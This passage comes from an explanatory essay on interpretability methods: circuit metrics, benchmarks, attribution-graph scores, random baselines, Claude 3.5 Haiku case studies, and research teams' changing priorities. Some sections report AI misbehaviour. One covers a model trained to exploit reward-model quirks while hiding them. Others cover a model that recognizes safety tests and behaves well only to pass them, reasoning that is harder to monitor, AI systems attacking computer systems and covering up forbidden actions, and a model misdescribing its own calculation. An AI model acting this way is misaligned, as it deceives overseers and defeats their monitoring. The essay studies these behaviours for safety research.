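This explains why, in earlier tests, ACDC recovered known circuits perfectly when activations were set to zero but did badly with corrupted activations. The answer key contained the edges that matter when activations are set to zero. When Miller and colleagues replaced it with the edges that matter under corrupted activations, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about any part of a network whose output is constant but not zero. A circuit without that part will look very bad when activations are set to zero and very good when they are corrupted.

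There is often no single correct value to substitute for the parts of the model that a test removes. For the names task, Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages if it should only explain which name the model outputs. But a circuit made of edges should be tested by removing edges, and the original test removed whole heads.

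### A shared benchmark for circuits

If every team chooses its own test, we can't tell whether a new method is better or just had an easier test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed corrupted versions and a private test set. Its circuit track covers the names task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The score for one circuit is

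f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, then f = 6/8 = 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the parts of a model that help it do a task, and the other is to reproduce the model's behavior, including the effects of parts that hurt its performance. A circuit without GPT-2's negative name movers might prefer "Mary" even more strongly than the full model does, which suits the first goal but not the second.

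The benchmark therefore has two metrics, both calculated over a range of circuit sizes so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. If f were 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.5.

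*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on this benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD on the names task was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching (EAP).

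Another team averaged the scores of four existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the names task with GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for the strongest version of EAP-IG. A ratio that high means the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. The team entered only three combinations of model and task, so the competition didn't produce a clear overall winner. Arad and colleagues left the leaderboard open for new entries.

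The benchmark also includes a small model trained to use a known circuit for the names task. For this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 names task (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
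| EAP with corrupted activations | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, sampling between inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, sampling between activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

In Arad and colleagues' results, EAP with average activations did much worse on GPT-2 than the three versions that use corrupted activations, but it was second best at finding the known circuit. The benchmark always tests circuits with corrupted activations, which may favour methods that use them in the search. The two columns also come from different models. Still, the results suggest that a near-perfect CMD isn't strong evidence that a method has found the right edges.

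### Scores calculated from an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers a single prompt and includes error nodes for what it leaves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph's influence comes from these nodes.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is a weighted average, across nodes, of the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.

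Suppose the output gets 0.7 of its input from feature F and 0.3 from an error node. F gets half of its own input from the prompt and half from another error node. The only path from the prompt to the output runs through F, so

replacement = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and F has a weight of 0.7:

completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.62

The completeness score credits the graph for identifying F as a contributor to the output, even though half of what activates F is unknown. The replacement score counts only the part of the path with no gaps.

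Long paths therefore lower the replacement score much more than they lower completeness. If every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score falls to 0.81 after two steps and about 0.48 after seven.

The two kinds of transcoder had nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores on the "telephone" prompt from the previous section, "Examiner interviews are available via".

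| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length could explain most of this difference. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If the "telephone" graphs had paths of similar length, we would expect replacement scores of roughly 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, which are close to the measured scores. So the per-layer features may explain each step almost as well but lose more of the signal over their longer paths.

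These scores describe graphs before pruning. To measure what pruning costs, Ameisen and colleagues count every node they remove as an error node. They give these results for another acronym prompt:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is much easier to read than one of 236, but almost a third of the weighted input in the smaller graph comes from nodes that it doesn't explain. The diagrams in the case studies are even simpler, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them.

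A low score is a useful warning because, as Hanna and colleagues note, a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes. A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because both scores describe the substitute model and neither measures how closely its mechanism matches the original's.

The graph for the cross-layer shortcut in the previous section would get a perfect score because it would have no error nodes, even though it lacked the path from X to Y. The scores are also computed with the attention patterns held fixed, so the Aunt Sally graph could score 1 without explaining why the model attended to "Sally". A wrong label doesn't lower the scores either, because they depend only on the numbers in the graph.

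### Comparing predictions with real changes

Researchers have to change something in the original model to find out whether it uses the same mechanism. In the case studies, they intervened on chosen groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on 20 prompts, removing every feature in turn.

The first test was whether a feature's total influence in the graph predicted how much removing the feature changed the model's output. Total influence predicted this better than the feature's direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports pruning by total influence.

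They then compared the influence the graph assigns between pairs of features with how much removing the earlier feature actually changed the later one. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The graph therefore predicts fairly well which effects will be larger.

A rank correlation doesn't measure the sizes of the effects. If a graph predicted drops of 1%, 2% and 3% and the real drops were 10%, 50% and 90%, the correlation would still be 1. The comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative. The method also guarantees some of the agreement, because direct effects inside the patched layers have to match the graph.

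A more demanding test makes the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compares the downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues changed an earlier feature, or pushed the residual stream in a random direction or in a direction that a feature reads. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, as would two changes of equal size about 37° apart. For other layers and kinds of change, the similarity after one layer was roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

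The errors grew significantly over later layers. The predicted direction of the change became less accurate gradually, but the predicted size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization denominators are part of the cause. In the original model, normalization can shrink a large change, but the local replacement model keeps using the old denominator.

Larger dictionaries generally improved the completeness and replacement scores but did slightly worse on this test, so a team that chose its dictionary only by the graph scores could end up with a less faithful model. Per-layer transcoders had errors in direction similar to those of cross-layer transcoders. Their errors in size were smaller after one layer but then grew slightly faster.

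These results seem worse than those of the case studies, where most interventions worked as predicted. But the case studies usually changed several features at once, measured only whether an effect went up or down, and used the layers that gave the largest effect. Both sets of results are compatible with graphs that are right about the main steps but unreliable about the details. Both tests also held the attention patterns fixed, so neither would detect a change that works mainly by redirecting attention.

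### What a random network can pass

Even a good score needs something to compare it with. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to give a positive result by chance.

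Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has a similar problem. Their suggested control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which can't have learned the mechanism in question. If B random networks give scores to compare with the trained network's, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

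With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. One test compared probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, with probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of it. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

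The other layers may still contain the information. A word like "terrible" reveals a lot about a review, and some of that information remains even after random layers have processed it. The comparison separates what the network computes from what was already in the words. In a third experiment, on the locations of cities and other places, the final layers of a trained Pythia model did clearly outperform random ones.

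Méloux and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues that found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in randomly initialized transformers. This finding concerns graphs more directly than the probe results do, because many graphs use such features as nodes. A node's sensible label is therefore weak evidence that training produced the feature.

Ameisen and colleagues compared their graphs with graphs of per-layer transcoders and of neurons, but not with graphs of a random network. I think a random network would be a useful control for the completeness and replacement scores, although each one would need its own transcoder. This control matters less for interventions that produce a specific answer. A random network has not learned any state capitals, so replacing its Texas features couldn't change its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

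For circuits, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned criteria similar to those of Wang and colleagues into formal statistical tests. Méloux and colleagues call this the closest existing version of what they recommend.

### When several circuits fit equally well

Random controls can't show which circuit is correct if several explain a trained network equally well. In a minimal example from Méloux and colleagues, two nodes, A and B, both copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The path through A and the path through B therefore explain the output equally well.

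If we set everything outside the circuit to 0, node A alone, node B alone, and the two together each reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit excludes the one with both nodes but leaves a tie between A and B. No general preference for simplicity can break this tie, because the two nodes are interchangeable.

We can settle the question with a different experiment, in which we set A to 1 when X is 0. The real network then outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit that contains only A. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every case correctly. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would give the same answer, because removing A from the network doesn't change the output.

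But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will tell the candidates apart, and a backup may work only on some prompts. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive studies of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even after selecting for faithfulness and small size.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, are statistical corrections that researchers introduced one at a time. This is their response to the view that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework.

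Others hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not we can identify it. Méloux and colleagues don't dispute this, but point out that the evidence still has to single out that algorithm. Researchers with more practical aims may care only whether an explanation is useful, but the same concern applies to them, because a method can look useful on a benchmark that has no random baseline.

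I think the two-path example is less worrying than it seems. Finding that A and B can each do the job shows that the network has a spare path, and the mistake would be to publish only one of them. Different-looking circuits can also have a lot in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges shared by most of their graphs recovered almost all of the performance. The more serious case is two circuits that imply different behavior on prompts nobody has tried. We can tell those apart with more experiments, but not with a higher score on the original prompts.

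### What a convincing test would combine

In the graph where Texas features connect Dallas to Austin, researchers could run a convincing test by writing down, before they intervene, how much the probability of "Austin" should fall if the Texas features lose half their strength. Halving the features keeps the change closer to the model's normal range than multiplying them by −4, and predicting the size of the fall is a stricter test than predicting only its direction. The researchers should also name features several layers later that they expect to change, since effects in the next layer are too easy to predict.

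The researchers would then repeat the experiment on cities and states not used to build the graph. They would try more than one kind of ablation, let the attention patterns change in some runs, and report the spread of results as well as the average. To look for backups, they would remove the Texas features from both the graph and the model and check whether the two still matched. As controls, they would change equally active features that are unimportant in the graph, and compare the graph's scores with those from randomized networks.

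Researchers would also need a rival explanation, such as a graph with only the direct paths from Dallas to Austin, and would test how well it predicts the same results. If both graphs predicted them equally well, the researchers should report both and say which experiment might distinguish them.

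## Claude 3.5 Haiku and the question of scale

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. Haiku was a harder test than GPT-2 small or an 18-layer research model because people were already using it for real work.

Haiku's 30-million-feature transcoder has a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so error nodes supply a substantial part of the MLP outputs in every graph. Anthropic described the study as a close look at simple tasks that represent ten important kinds of behaviour.

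### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in training.

The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group called "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin" features and directly raise the score of "Austin". "Dallas" features also have direct edges to "Austin", the shortcut we would expect from memorization.

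One late feature is active when the answer, "Austin", is likely to come next, yet it lowers the score of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues often found such features in the last layers of the model and suspect that they regulate its confidence, but don't know exactly what they do.

The researchers then suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", so the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

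They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated this experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Similar swaps in Haiku worked for places that aren't US states, although some needed stronger changes, perhaps because those places' features fit less naturally into a circuit for state capitals.

The swap is the most convincing of these experiments. Suppressing features can change an answer just by damaging the model, but damage would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers inserted. As with Gemma, such large changes don't show how much the model normally relies on the two-step route.

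### Planning a rhyme

The researchers also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected it to improvise, writing the second line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

In the graph for "rabbit", however, features for the sound of "it" on the last token of the first line activated features for rhyming words. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then fed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

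If the model chooses the last word at the newline, changing its features there should change that word. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position at a time. The last word was affected only when they made the change at the newline.

The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model produce a transition that suited "habit" instead. When the model wrote the whole line again, it restructured the sentence to reach the new ending.

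The researchers repeated the experiment on 25 randomly chosen poems, adding either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word. The new line ended with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

I think this is good evidence of planning, because a feature that only raised the score of the last word would not make the earlier words lead up to it. But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the added feature overrode the rhyme scheme. The 70% figure therefore measures how well an artificial plan can steer the model, not how often the model plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder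 may have lacked the right features.

### A model with a hidden goal

Another case in the study is closer to a safety audit. In separate work, Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit the quirks of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The model had been trained on fictional research claiming, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these quirks and penalized it for mentioning them, and it began to exploit the others too.

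Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found a feature for the quirks described in the fictional research. In ordinary text, the feature was active almost only in discussions of that research. But it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried between a user and an assistant, whatever the topic. When they removed the conversation format, it was active on only one of the same 100 questions and statements.

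They identified several related features, and attribution graphs showed these features contributing to the strange behaviour. Suppressing them had the following effects:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911 after a list of law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote after the same list | 56% | 0% |
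| Best ingredient for soup | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

In the soup graph, the features for reward models contributed to "chocolate", but features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, unexpectedly contributed more. Training seems to have given the model a habit of suggesting chocolate that is separate from its general goal of pleasing reward models. We could not have told these two causes apart by reading the model's answers.

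However, the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, and the text they used to train the transcoder included the fictional research. These conditions made the task much easier than finding an unknown goal in a model whose developers don't suspect one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model should reduce concern only slightly, because their method could easily miss the relevant computation.

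### How often the graphs were informative

The researchers chose to present the successful cases above, and they describe them as a biased sample. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the published cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The estimate of a quarter is useful but imprecise, because it depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what they found satisfying. They say it is hard to quantify. A team with a better transcoder couldn't show an improvement just by reporting success on half its prompts, since it might have picked easier ones. A fairer comparison would use a fixed set of prompts and count how many of the resulting explanations correctly predicted the effect of an intervention.

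The low success rate matters less to a researcher who wants to know whether language models can plan, because one clear example is enough. But successes in other cases don't help a company investigating a particular harmful response if the graph for that response ends in error nodes.

### Compute, text length and researchers' time

Whether attribution graphs work at scale depends partly on what is getting larger. A bigger model makes the transcoder harder to train, a longer text makes each graph bigger, and more graphs take people more time to study.

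Ameisen and colleagues point out that training a transcoder is mostly a one-time job, since researchers can reuse it for every graph they later draw for the same model. They estimated that training one for Gemma-2-2B would take 210 hours on one H100, or nearly nine days, and Haiku's transcoder has 15 times as many features.

Models with more layers also require more computing resources, because each cross-layer feature needs more decoder vectors. The average is 13.5 per feature in a 26-layer model like Gemma-2-2B and would be 30.5 in a 60-layer model. Ordinary transcoders avoid this growth, and Ameisen and colleagues say researchers can still get useful results with them, or even with the model's own neurons.

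Long texts cause a different problem. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 10-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes and roughly 2.8 million pairs of nodes. A 1,000-token prompt would have about 235,000 nodes and roughly 28 billion pairs. Not every pair has an edge, and pruning removes most of the edges, but the graph still grows much faster than the text.

A graph also explains only one step of writing. In the couplet, "rabbit" was an obvious word to investigate, but if a model writes 100,000 tokens over hours of programming before doing something harmful, a researcher has to decide which of those tokens to explain. The harmful command may be easy to explain because the model had already written down a plan to run it. The model might have made the important decision thousands of tokens earlier, or reached it gradually.

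Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, someone with practice can often spot the main mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. If every attempt took 90 minutes and one in four succeeded, each useful graph would take six hours of work on average. The true figure may be lower, because researchers can give up on a bad graph early.

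Grouping features automatically, as in the probe-prompting method described earlier, could save much of this time. But automated readers still make many mistakes, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it ranked similar-looking features.

### How far one explanation reaches

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether an explanation of one prompt applies to others by asking Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the language-independent parts of the three graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. So comparing only the pruned graphs would have made the model's three calculations look less alike than they were.

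The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features in each language with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a word similar to "small" in that language. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat made the model give the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. The synonym features had to be several times stronger than normal, but the answer changed at about the same strength in each language.

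To look beyond single words, the researchers compared which features were active on paragraphs and their translations. Features in the middle layers overlapped the most. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. This is encouraging for work on large models, because a bigger model may reuse its features more widely even though it has more of them.

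The lookup feature for 6 + 9 was also active in unexpected places, such as academic citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

These examples show that some mechanisms are quite general, but the researchers had to check each new use separately. The citation graph contained features for journals' founding dates, which the model doesn't need for a simple sum. Someone who had studied only sums would know part of how the model predicts the year, but not how it recognizes that the citation requires addition.

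### Graphs of other models

Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so we can't compare its size with that of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model that *circuit-tracer* supports. A new model still needs its own transcoders before anyone can draw this kind of graph for it.

Some people are still improving the method on small models. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces both the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 with learned features. One transcoder learns features for the queries and another for the keys, usually with 10 to 20 active per token, and together they reconstruct each head's attention pattern. A third learns features for the values that attention copies. This could fill the gap that fixed attention patterns leave in Haiku's graphs, but GPT-2 is far smaller and simpler than a commercial model.

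### Why two teams changed their priorities

On December 1, 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how neural networks work. They now choose specific safety problems and turn to more complicated methods only when simpler ones fail.

Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This simple technique worked better than sparse autoencoders and did not require a graph of how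 the model recognized tests.

Nanda and colleagues also had doubts about the older goal. They list several obstacles:

- Feature dictionaries leave a large error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- Models compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes the results of such experiments hard to interpret.
- Many important behaviours now depend on long written reasoning, repeated sampling and the use of outside tools, so the process to explain is much longer than one prediction.

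The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regretted judging them by reconstruction error and sparsity. A lower error was clearly better, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the features to be useful. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

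They still consider full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and they credit feature-based methods with discoveries such as the planning of rhymes. Their own approach also leaves room for curiosity, but they try to limit initial exploration to two weeks and then look for a task that tests what they have learned. That limit would be hard to meet with a new cross-layer transcoder, because training the Gemma-2-2B version described above would take nearly nine days on one H100.

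A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who had also led the Haiku study, wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models do at other levels of detail.

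His reasons come largely from the behaviour of newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the team has worked hard to find out why.

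When researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as a person would, but its attribution graph showed two parallel calculations. A monitor that detected such mismatches would be valuable, but it would have to check a huge number of responses, and a person can take an hour or two to read one graph. I think graphs are therefore better suited to investigating a few selected responses than to monitoring all of them.

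Anthropic has developed faster ways to get a first impression of a model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, then checked the findings with independent methods.

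A description like this is much easier to read than hundreds of nodes. But it describes an activation at one point in the network and has no edges, so it can suggest that the model has recognized a test without showing what led to the recognition or how the model used it. The description may also be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. An auditor could use such descriptions to find a suspicious token and then draw a graph for that token.

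### The case for continuing

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues defended graphs by arguing that guessing a mechanism is often harder than testing it. Someone who already suspects that a model plans its rhymes can check with simpler tools, but the researchers had expected the model to improvise, and the graph showed them where to look. If a researcher without a graph needed a dozen guesses to find the right mechanism and three hours to test each one, the search would take 36 hours, compared with an hour or two for a good graph of a model that already has a transcoder.

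DeepMind's team largely agrees that feature-based methods are good at producing unexpected ideas, but disagrees about whether those ideas are worth the resources they take. The Haiku study can't settle this because it didn't compare a group using graphs with a group investigating the same behaviours using only prompts, simple classifiers and steering. The Haiku researchers called their approach, which uses cross-layer transcoders, a stepping stone and expected to replace it.

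Others think that researchers gave up on the network's own neurons too early. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable without a feature dictionary. He calls this a working hypothesis, but it challenges much of the reasoning that led to transcoders. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

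He now blames those results mainly on poor tools and weaknesses in the older models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. They estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. They did not yet understand another 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

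Cammarata also rejects an example he helped make famous, the car feature in *Zoom In* that spread into neurons for dogs. He now says the network wasn't storing the car there, because no later neuron combines those dog neurons to recover it. He improved InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

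According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things started by detecting one thing and later came to detect related things too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". The phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the neuron looks confusing to anyone who doesn't know how it developed.

His percentages depend on judgement. Counting weaker activations tends to give a neuron more related jobs, and people can disagree about whether two uses are the same job. An understandable neuron may also be too broad to explain a particular prediction. As we saw earlier, transcoder features were far better than single neurons at picking out specific two-word phrases, so a graph of neurons might need several neurons to represent what a transcoder captures with one node.

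If Cammarata is right, researchers could draw graphs of very large models without training a transcoder, and the graphs would have no error nodes, but researchers would still have to deal with a great many active neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes a related Goodfire result for models that divide their neurons into groups called experts. Removing the weakest 92% of the neurons' activations increased the loss by only 2.9%. But that leaves 800 of every 10,000 activations, and Arora and colleagues found that even much smaller neuron circuits were hard for a person to read. The post also notes that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on commercial models whose architectures are secret, though testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to carry over.
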